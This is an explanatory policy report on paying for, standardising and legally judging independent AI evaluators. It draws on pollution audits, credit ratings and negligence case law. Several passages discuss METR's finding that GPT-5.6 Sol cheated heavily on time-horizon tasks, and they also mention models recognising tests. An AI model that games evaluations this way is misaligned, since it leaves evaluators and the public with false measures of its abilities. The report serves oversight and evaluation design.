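It is less clear that developers prefer lenient assessors. A developer that wants to fix a dangerous flaw before release benefits from a strict one, and praise from a strict assessor is more reassuring to a nervous customer. Developers also have few assessors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that outside organizations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI, and many of these organizations specialize. Apollo concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. A developer that dislikes Apollo's findings would struggle to get a second opinion from an equally qualified rival, but it can go without an assessment where no law requires one.

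A legal duty to undergo assessment would remove that option, but it would also attract new assessors, making it easier to shop for a lenient one. Weil, a law professor, expects competition among IVOs to lower standards in this way. A mandate that lets developers choose their assessor could therefore make the bias worse than it is now.

A developer can also get a favourable report from a strict assessor. Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints that developers have withheld details of their models and set very short deadlines. An evaluator who runs out of time is more likely to miss a dangerous ability, and a hurried reader may take the failure to find it as proof that the model lacks it. Developers can also run many tests and publish only the best results. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, according to research cited in *The AI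 Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

There is almost no direct evidence on whether reports about AI have become more lenient. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* includes a simulation of evaluator capture with invented AI companies, but it measures how far a few companies come to dominate the market, not leniency. When simple rules steered the simulated actors, adding the evaluators' business interests raised market concentration by 0.041 on a standard index from 0 to 1, a change that could easily be chance. When language models played the parts, concentration fell by 0.029, in a sample of two. Industries with longer records offer better evidence.

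### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire and pay an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the plant and to the state regulator. The High Court set up the scheme with safeguards. Audit teams need recertification every two years, and an audit firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its certification if it files inaccurate reports.

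These safeguards did not work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found before their study began that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

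With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. About half the plants stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- Assignment: they picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Payment: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
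- Back-checks: engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors often reported figures just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

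| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks put in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved and did not just attract more honest ones.

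About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also lower at the reformed plants than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom took severe action against plants slightly over a limit, but threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when readings were above ten times the limit.

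The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a package, but it cannot isolate the effect of any one of them, because every reformed plant received the same treatment and the sample was too small to divide further. There is weaker evidence for two of the changes. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect if nothing else changed then. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they began to expect checks there too.

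No comparable evidence isolates the effect of central payment. The researchers argue that a central pool would achieve little if plants could still choose their auditors, since auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. They also expect assigning auditors to fail if the fee is too low to cover the work, and higher pay to fail if nobody checks the audits. A pooled fund for AI that is justified by the Gujarat results should therefore also include assigned auditors and back-checks.

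Back-checks would be harder to use in AI. Two technicians who sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one of them cheated or was careless. Model evaluators have no common instrument. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how it counted cheating. If a second evaluator reached a different figure, the gap might reflect leniency, a different scoring rule or a different amount of effort to bring out the model's full ability. An AI back-check would have to fix the scoring rule and the level of effort in advance, or test only the parts of a report that another team can repeat exactly.

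Gujarat also had a regulator that punished bad results. More truthful reports on AI would change what developers do only if regulators, customers or insurers acted on them. The researchers warn that their findings may not carry over to other sectors, and that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over time.

### What credit ratings show

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate securities built from mortgages. A bank that could not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could try another, and agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky loans. The value of the securities collapsed when the housing market did. Critics of IVOs often cite this history as a warning, as do Kalkar and colleagues.

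Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater.

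The rise in S&P's ratings looks like bias, but comparing them with Moody's cannot show which agency was right, because Moody's was already charging issuers. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, checked ratings against defaults. He found that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings predicted defaults better and earlier, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. He argues that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more non-public information, which would mean S&P's ratings rose because S&P had learned more about the bonds.

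Bonsall's measure tests accuracy more directly. His explanation also fits the lower-quality bonds, where private information might matter most, but it does less to explain why bonds that brought higher fees received higher ratings. Later studies of other ratings suggest bias. Duflo and colleagues cite one in which an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Another found that the ratings two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

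Payment may not have been the main cause of the worst ratings. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that reputation can keep ratings sound under either payment model, and that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities, so a high rating was worth buying even if nobody believed it. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping for ratings inflates them but argues that banning issuer payment would not be enough to make them accurate.

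For AI, Bonsall's finding is the hardest for critics of developer payment to answer, because cutting the financial tie could make an assessor more impartial but less well informed, unless the law also gave it a right to see the evidence. Legal reliance is a danger for AI as well. If a certificate protected a developer from lawsuits, the developer would have a reason to buy one whether or not the assessment was any good. Weil objects to such protection because it encourages developers to do only what earns it.

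### What might keep a paid assessor honest

Defenders of issuer payment argue that a rating agency's business depends on its credibility, so no single fee is large enough to justify losing investors' trust. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out this argument before citing evidence against it. Duflo and colleagues found some support for it even in Gujarat, where more accurate auditors could charge somewhat higher prices. They also suggest that reputation works better in markets with few assessors, and AI evaluation is such a market today. But they add that American experience shows reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

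For reputation to discourage biased reports, readers must also be able to discover mistakes. When a company defaults, the default is public and anyone can look up its old credit rating. An AI evaluator's mistake may stay hidden for years, because a dangerous ability leaves no trace until someone uses it. Even then, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the evaluator was careless or the ability was hard to find.

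Working repeatedly for the same developer can improve an assessor's reports as well as bias them. An assessor that returns each year learns how the developer's systems work and can notice what has changed. If the assessor also serves other developers, getting caught flattering one of them would make its reports on all of them less credible. That deterrent is weaker if every client would rather have a flattering report.

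Lawsuits and disciplinary action can also deter leniency, but they do little if nobody looks for misconduct. Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they could lose their certification for it. The regulator regarded the reports as useless and reviewed most only as a formality. Nobody routinely inspects AI evaluators' files either.

Product testing is the defenders' best example. Manufacturers pay UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical goods and many other products, and its safety mark is widely trusted. Weil replies that this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want a safe one and the manufacturer gains from a test they trust. Harm from AI often falls on people who did not buy or use the system, as when a rogue model attacks an unrelated company, and customers have less reason to pay to protect them. He adds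 that UL earned its authority while it worked for fire insurers, who lost money when its judgements were wrong.

His reply is persuasive for the most serious risks, such as an AI system that helps a stranger make a weapon. It is weaker for everyday failures. A company whose coding agent deletes its files bears the damage itself, so it has the same reasons as the toaster buyer to want honest tests. But it is not enough for readers to bear the risk. Investors in mortgage securities stood to lose their own money, and inflated ratings spread anyway. Buyers must also be able to tell a good test from a bad one and have no separate reason to want the label.

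### Who else could choose and pay

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to payment by the assessed company, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, an industry-wide levy, or a mixture. They find little evidence on how well any of these works and recommend none. They favour more attention to insurers and regulators, who have a stronger interest in accuracy than developers do. Weil would have insurers take over the IVO's role.

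Kalkar and colleagues looked for models in other fields. Each has a drawback if applied to AI:

| Existing body | Who pays | Drawback as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, which oversees American auditors | Listed companies and broker-dealers, through compulsory fees | The fees pay for the overseer; companies still choose and pay their auditors |
| Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator that can order an outside review of a firm | The firm under review | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer, and someone must define when a review is justified |
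| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over content decisions | Meta, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million | The trust depends on Meta for further money |
| International Accord, on safety in garment factories | Brands that sign up, on a sliding scale | Brands can decline to join |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers | Funders must stay out of the review of projects |

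The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose closely resembles the Gujarat design. The law would require developers to pay in advance, much as American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines since 1992. A separate administrator would choose the assessor from a list of qualified bodies, and a developer could object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The administrator would keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original assessor could veto.

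The voluntary fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would be quicker to set up. An independent nonprofit would run it, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would recruit the first members and provide the initial funding. But a developer that disliked the results could stop contributing.

Under a compulsory fund, assessors would still want repeat work, so they would have a reason to please the administrator. Assignment also needs enough assessors to choose from. The Gujarat researchers had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to do much the same job, whereas a test for biological risks might have two or three qualified candidates in the world. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that rotation breaks continuity, because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning a client's business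 takes time, which would build expertise but bring back some familiarity between assessor and client.

A public body could assign the assessors. Weil doubts that governments can police private verifiers, since a government with enough expertise to second-guess them would need them less. This objection applies more to judging reports than to assigning work, because drawing a name from a list takes little technical skill. Deciding who belongs on the list and re-testing assessors' results still take a great deal. A public body is also open to political pressure. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a nongovernmental body might avoid changes of government, funding restrictions and public-sector salary caps.

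Government could also pay for the work, as it does for AISI, which reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The developer then pays the evaluator nothing, but taxpayers cover a cost that developers create and profit from, and a minister who dislikes the findings can cut the budget.

Business customers have an interest in accurate results, at least about failures that would hurt them. But they rarely have access to the developer information that a thorough test needs, and each has a reason to wait for another customer to pay. They would also have little reason to fund tests for harm to outsiders, the gap Weil identified.

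Philanthropic funding keeps the assessor independent of both developers and governments, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. METR's fundraising shows that donors can be generous to one organization, but donors also decide which risks get attention and can withdraw suddenly. They cannot compel a developer to cooperate.

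## What counts as careful work

Independence protects evaluators from pressure, but they may still write weak prompts, misread logs or stop testing too soon. Courts judge poor work against the standard of care, which is what an ordinary competent member of the same profession would have done. An auditor who knew too little fails to meet that standard, even if they tried hard.

Judges rarely know what a competent auditor does, so they rely on expert witnesses and the profession's written standards. Model evaluation has experts but few settled standards, so it is harder to prove in court whether an evaluator was careful.

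### How a written standard becomes evidence

American auditing standards generally require a firm to check what customers owe with the customers or another knowledgeable outside source. In the case of the bank that lent money relying on accounts with invented sales, if the audit firm's file shows that it looked only at invoices supplied by managers, the bank's expert can point to the requirement and to the gap in the file. The firm may reply that it had other evidence that was just as good. Without such a reply, its departure from the standard is evidence of negligence.

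In *Lloyd Cheyham v Littlejohn* (1987), an English judge held that accounting standards are very strong but not conclusive evidence of proper practice, and that an unjustified departure from them will count as a breach of duty. American courts take a similar view of compliance. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a criminal case about misleading accounts, eight expert witnesses testified that the auditors' treatment was consistent with professional standards, but the jury convicted the auditors. The appeal court upheld the verdict and approved the trial judge's instruction that compliance may be very persuasive evidence without being conclusive.

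Courts are warier of custom, meaning what a trade usually does, written down or not. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A government station broadcast weather reports twice a day that would have warned the crews to take shelter, as four other tows did. The crews missed the reports because the only radios on board belonged to the tugs' masters and did not work. The tugs' owner argued that most coastal operators did not supply radios either.

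The court rejected this argument. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires (Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* reproduces the opinion). Suitable radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and at least one line already supplied them. Strictly, the case concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy, but courts have cited it in negligence cases ever since. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington State court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that young.

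English courts have deferred more to professional opinion. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, even if other doctors disagree. The leading case on the test's limits, *Bolitho* (1997), concerned a two-year-old with breathing difficulties who had a cardiac arrest after a doctor failed to attend him. Five experts testified that any competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway, and three said they would not have. The claim failed because the judge considered the three a respectable body of opinion. The House of Lords agreed, but added that a judge may reject professional opinion that cannot withstand "logical analysis", as isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* records.

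Judges have seldom used that power. *Bolitho* cites two examples, and *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, describes both. In *Hucks v Cole* a doctor knew that a patient's sores contained dangerous organisms and did not prescribe penicillin. Several distinguished doctors said they would not have prescribed it either, but the court found no proper reason for running a grave risk that was easy to avoid. The other case concerned a practice among Hong Kong lawyers, and the comment suggests that judges, as lawyers themselves, felt more able to condemn other lawyers. They would probably feel less able to condemn a specialist in language models.

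### What an accounting firm has to show

The accounting standards define care through tasks that leave a record. Due care requires a firm to take on only work it can do competently, assign each task to someone able to do it, and have senior staff review junior staff's work. Professional skepticism means, for example, that an auditor does not accept managers' explanation of a sudden jump in sales without other evidence, even if they confirm it in writing.

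Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. Auditors need more of it where the risk of error is greater, and they generally trust a bank's own statement over a client's record of what the bank said. The standards set out what to consider when choosing a sample of invoices to check, but leave its size to the auditor's judgement.

An American firm must keep its audit records for seven years, and under PCAOB rules spoken explanations alone are not persuasive evidence that it carried out a test. A firm that did the work but didn't record it is therefore in much the same trouble as one that skipped it. The partner who reviews the audit from outside the team also works from these records, and usually cannot have led either of the client's last two audits.

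An evaluator could take on most of these duties without changing its scientific methods. It could read transcripts as well as scores, have a colleague outside the team challenge the conclusion, and keep a file that a stranger could follow. But evaluators lack a text that a court would accept as the profession's own account of how to do these things.

### The guidance that evaluators have

The nearest equivalent is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July. The network has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, and wrote the document for outside evaluators. Several of its recommendations are specific enough for an expert witness to use:

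- Before testing, define the ability in question and explain why the chosen test measures it.
- Split the test questions into separate sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. Evaluators who tune on the questions they report can overstate a model's ability, and the network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes.
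- Keep full logs, along with the model version, the provider, the prompts and the settings, including those tried and discarded.
- State whether safeguards were on, and why.
- Read transcripts for refusals, errors and cheating, and check automated scoring against human judgement on a sample.
- Report uncertainty, and any sign that the model recognized the test.

The document has no legal force and covers only automated tests of what models can do, scored mostly by software or by another model. It excludes tests of AI agents, of how a model tends to behave, of safeguards, and of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It also excludes the interpretation of results. It therefore doesn't cover METR's time-horizon work, Apollo's insider-trading demonstration, or much of the testing that matters most for dangerous abilities, although the network notes that many of the document's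 practices apply to agents too.

For agents, the network refers readers to METR's example protocol and to a draft from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. NIST announced the draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is voluntary, and NIST asked readers to help sort existing best practices from emerging ones. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered its researchers' findings on agent reliability. NIST's announcement describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", a phrase that a lawyer defending an evaluator would probably quote.

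NIST followed this with a second draft in August. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) helps an organization assemble its own set of tests for an AI system, to apply "as needed". That flexibility is useful to the organization but gives a court little to measure the organization's testing against.

Other texts have more force but less detail. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible, sound on their own terms (internal validity) and applicable to real conditions (external validity). AEF-1 deals mainly with an evaluator's independence, access and disclosure. ISO, the international standards body, has a standard for managing AI within an organization (ISO/IEC 42001) and an older one for testing laboratories of every kind (ISO/IEC 17025). The laboratory standard requires validated methods and an estimate of measurement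 uncertainty, but it has no rule on how much effort to put into drawing out a model's best performance. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that ISO standards are not law in themselves, but that regulators adopt them or companies write them into contracts.

Following custom would not help an evaluator's defence much, because most published results leave out basic facts. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the setting that controls randomness in the model's answers. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party reported results. Where several organizations reported the same measure, their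 scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

These are public benchmark scores of every kind, many from developers themselves, so they are weak evidence of METR's or AISI's habits. Some of the missing details may also exist in private files. The comparison with the tugs is still close, because writing down the prompt and settings takes almost no effort and some evaluators already do it. A court that followed Hand could find that the rest fell short of reasonable care, even if leaving these details out is common practice.

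### Fifty attempts, no success

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a test network 50 times, and the model fails every time. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

The result is compatible with a model that succeeds about once in 17 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 99.75% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper bound on the success rate to 1%, the evaluator would need 299 attempts without a success.

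The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that each one is a valid test. If the model refused in 30 of the 50 attempts, only 20 measured its ability. If the evaluator gave the model ten tasks five times each, and a model that fails a task once would fail it every time, the evaluator has only ten independent observations.

| What happened | Attempts that count | 95% upper bound |
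|---|---|---|
| 50 independent attempts | 50 | 5.8% |
| 50 attempts, of which 30 were refusals | 20 | 13.9% |
| 10 tasks, 5 identical outcomes on each | 10 | 25.9% |
| 299 independent attempts | 299 | 1.0% |

Real repeats usually fall somewhere between independent and identical. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), describes a method that handles them better than assuming either extreme. The method accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, and estimates how a model would do both on the test questions and on the wider class of similar questions. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks.

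This arithmetic does not account for the larger uncertainty, which is elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out the model's full ability. The 5.8% figure applies only to the prompts, tools, time and computing budget that the evaluator used. UK AISI has published evidence that larger budgets raise success rates in cyber tasks. If another team gives the same model better tools and it succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts, the first result is still correct for the conditions of that test, but anyone who took it as a limit on the model's ability was badly misled.

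A careful report of the 50 failures would state:

- the number of attempts, separate tasks and refusals, and the upper bound that follows;
- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the prompts, tools and budget, and any obvious method the evaluator did not try, such as further training on similar tasks;
- evidence that success was possible, for instance that a person solved the task and the scoring software recognized the solution;
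- any sign that the model knew it was under test, with a warning that the absence of such signs proves little;
- the date, and the changes that would make the result obsolete.

The last item follows a suggestion from Brundage and colleagues, who want findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The evaluator should also avoid summarizing the result as "the model cannot break into networks". An accurate summary would be that the model did not do so in 50 attempts under stated conditions.

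Some failures would look negligent to almost any judge. An evaluator that counted refusals as failed attempts without disclosing it, or never checked that its scoring software worked, would struggle to find a respectable expert to defend it. It is harder to say whether running 50 attempts instead of 299 is negligent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person must take a precaution when its cost is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If an attempt costs $20, the extra 249 cost about $5,000. If a missed ability could lead to $50 million of damage, the extra attempts are worth making if they reduce the probability of that damage by more than 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that reduction well, but under Hand's formula more testing is justified for severe harms, at least while testing is cheap.

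An evaluator should not be judged with hindsight. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), an English appeal court refused to blame an anaesthetist for a danger that the profession had not recognized at the time of the 1947 operation. An evaluator is likewise answerable for the elicitation methods that competent evaluators knew when it ran the test. Because these methods improve within months, the two sides in a lawsuit would have to argue about what evaluators knew in a particular month. A dated standard would make that much easier to settle.

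### Three numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR did a great deal of work for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol and still could not settle on one estimate of the model's time horizon. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR scored cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded cheating, and over 270 hours if it scored cheating as success.

The wide spread comes partly from the method. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success, and reads the time horizon off it. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. The result for a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol therefore depends heavily on a few long tasks. METR also found more cheating by this model than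 by any other public model it had tested in the same software setup.

In an earlier report, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an ordinary range of uncertainty of 75 to 350 minutes, the top being under five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, changing the scoring rule alone moved the estimate about 24-fold, between 11.3 and 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. A customer comparing models would reach opposite conclusions from the two figures.

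A claimant who wanted to call METR's scoring negligent would have to explain which choice was right, and each has a respectable defence:

- Scoring cheating as failure fits the purpose of the test, because a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loophole had not been there, so the figure may be too low.
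- Scoring cheating as success avoids underrating a model that gets what it wants by other means, which may matter more for safety. But it credits the model with skills that it did not use.
- Excluding the attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which made the estimate highly uncertain.

Under the *Bolam* test, METR would need to show only that a responsible body of evaluators would have scored the attempts the same way, for reasons that survive logical analysis. It could meet that test with any of the three rules. An American jury might be less deferential, but it too would hear credible experts on each side. METR's best defence is that scoring cheating as failure was already its standard method, so it did not pick the rule after seeing which figure it preferred. But METR wrote that standard itself, and Hand warned that a profession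 may never set its own tests.

A court could more easily find negligence in how an evaluator handled the problem. An evaluator that never read the transcripts would have missed the cheating, which the International Network tells evaluators to look for. An evaluator that published only the 11.3-hour figure, knowing that another reasonable rule gave 270 hours, would have misled its readers. METR read the transcripts and did not publish the 11.3-hour figure alone.

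The law on medical advice gives some support to this distinction between method and disclosure. In *Rogers v Whitaker*, Australia's highest court rejected the *Bolam* test for warnings about the risks of treatment and asked what a reasonable person in the patient's position would expect to hear. The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in 2015. These rulings rest on a patient's right to decide about their own body, so they may not extend to the readers of a test report. But the reasoning is attractive here because evaluators know best how to score a cheating attempt, while a judge can tell without much help whether readers needed to know that the scoring changed the answer.

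METR's conclusion about risk is easier to challenge than its scoring, because it rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An auditor who accepted a client's figures in place of a failed test would depart from auditing standards. METR disclosed what it relied on, and no standard for evaluators prohibited that reliance. In a lawsuit, whether METR had been careful enough would depend on the two sides' expert witnesses.

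### Writing the rules early

These cases are a fair argument for writing standards soon. Without standards, each dispute would begin with an argument about what competent evaluators do, and an evaluator with an eccentric method could usually find a colleague to defend it. A published standard would also help honest evaluators negotiate. An evaluator that asks for six more days of access could cite a requirement instead of only its own preference, as it must today.

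Manheim and colleagues argue that writing fixed standards now would be actively harmful. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then gained image input and image generation. They conclude that an audit standard suited to the first version would have been wholly inadequate for the last. Fixed limits also encourage developers to get as close to them as possible, and published tests can leak into the training data for later models. Competing standards from different bodies add to the problem when nobody is responsible for declaring one obsolete.

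METR's record illustrates the risk of writing specific evaluation tasks into a rule. In January 2026, less than a year after it introduced the time-horizon method, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. A rule requiring the original tasks would have made evaluators keep using some that METR had since judged inadequate. Because compliance with a standard is strong evidence of care, an outdated standard would also protect evaluators that followed it, while those that used a better new method would have to justify the departure.

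Manheim and colleagues want a permanent audit standards board that includes developers, auditors, regulators and members of the public. They would base it on the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules and issues guidance as new questions arise. The AI board would write mainly principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, along with a few minimum rules, and interpret them for new cases. It could issue guidance on a scoring dispute like METR's within months.

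They admit that a board would not by itself prevent industry from capturing the standards. Accounting gives some reason to worry, since the profession wrote its own auditing standards for listed companies until Congress gave the task to the PCAOB after Enron. An AI board would also have to draw its experts from the same small pool as the evaluators and developers, so its members would have the same conflicts of interest that trouble assessments.

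The paper's claim that creating standards is harmful seems too strong for the parts of the work that change slowly. A rule that evaluators record the model version, keep their logs and report refusals will not go out of date when the next model appears. Some of the paper's own proposals would also last, such as that auditors should report a safety failure even if the developer fixed it before release, and that the terms of their confidentiality agreements should be public. Elicitation methods and particular test questions change much faster, so they belong in guidance that a board can revise, and evaluators should have a duty to use methods that are current at the date of the test.

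A standard could address the cheating problem without deciding how to score cheating. It could require evaluators to choose a scoring rule before they test the model (preregistration) and to publish the results under other reasonable rules whenever the choice of rule changes the conclusion. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would largely have complied. An evaluator that published only the most convenient of the three figures would have breached a written requirement, and a claimant could prove the breach without asking a judge to decide how to measure an AI model.

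## Who can sue an accounting firm over a wrong opinion

An accounting firm that falls below the standard of care is liable to only some of the people who lose money as a result. The client has the easiest claim because it can sue on the engagement letter and need only show that the firm worked without reasonable skill and that a loss resulted.

Even a client can lose its suit against an auditor if the client's own managers committed the fraud that the auditor missed. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court confirmed that the managers' fraud usually counts as the company's own, so a trustee suing on behalf of a bankrupt company generally cannot recover from its auditors.

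A relying party has a harder time suing. Suppose the bank in the earlier example, which relied on accounts with invented sales, lent the company $100 million in June. The firm had signed its clean opinion in March and had never heard of the bank. The company then collapsed, and the bank recovered nothing. If the bank can prove carelessness, causation and loss, the case depends on whether the firm owed it a duty of care, and courts have decided that in several ways.

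### New York and the rubber importer

The strictest rule comes from the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). The auditors of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, knew that it borrowed heavily to finance its business. In February 1924 they certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, and gave Stern 32 numbered copies without being told who would see them. Stern was insolvent. An employee had added $706,843 of invented sales to the ledger, and the auditors could not say that they had looked at the 17 invoices behind the entry, which had no shipping numbers. Ultramares, a finance company, asked Stern for a certified balance sheet, received one of the copies and made Stern a series of loans. After Stern went bankrupt, a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for negligence.

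Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo agreed that a jury could find the audit careless, but held that the auditors owed a duty of care only to Stern. Otherwise, he wrote, a "thoughtless slip or blunder" might expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Manufacturers could already be liable to strangers injured by their products, but he declined to extend that rule to careless words that cost people money.

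Cardozo had to explain why the result differed from an earlier case, in which a seller of beans asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The certificate was wrong, the buyer overpaid, and the court allowed the buyer to sue the weighers. Cardozo said the whole purpose of the weighing was to inform that buyer, whereas Stern's audit was mainly for Stern's own benefit.

The court did not protect auditors from fraud claims, and it ordered a new trial on that part of the case. An auditor commits fraud by certifying something as a known fact without knowing whether it is true, or by stating an opinion it does not hold. Very careless work can be evidence of either.

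In *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), the same court set out when a relationship comes close enough to privity, meaning a direct contract, for a relying party to sue. The accountants must have known that the client would use the report for a particular purpose and that a known party intended to rely on it for that purpose. They must also have done something that linked them to that party and showed they understood its reliance. Deciding two cases together, the court dismissed the claim of a lender that had no dealings with the auditors. It allowed the claim of another, which the auditors knew was the client's main lender and often spoke to directly. A New York appeal court was still applying the test in 2013, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Criteria for Accountant's Liability to Third Parties in Absence of Contractual Relationship* (2013).

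The bank that lost $100 million fails this test. It would still fail if the company had told the accounting firm about the loan but the firm had never dealt with the bank.

### A limited group of readers

Most American courts have preferred section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. Under this rule, people who carelessly supply false information to guide others in business are liable to a limited group whom they intend to inform, or know their client intends to inform. The loss must come from a transaction that the supplier knew the information would influence, or one much like it.

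In the Restatement's examples, an auditor is liable to a lender if the client said it needed the audit to get a $50,000 loan, even if nobody named the lender or the client ended up borrowing from a different one. If the auditor agreed to the work on the understanding that only one named bank would see the report, it is not liable to other banks. It is also not liable to a bank that relies on an ordinary annual audit done for no particular purpose, although auditors know that banks read such audits.

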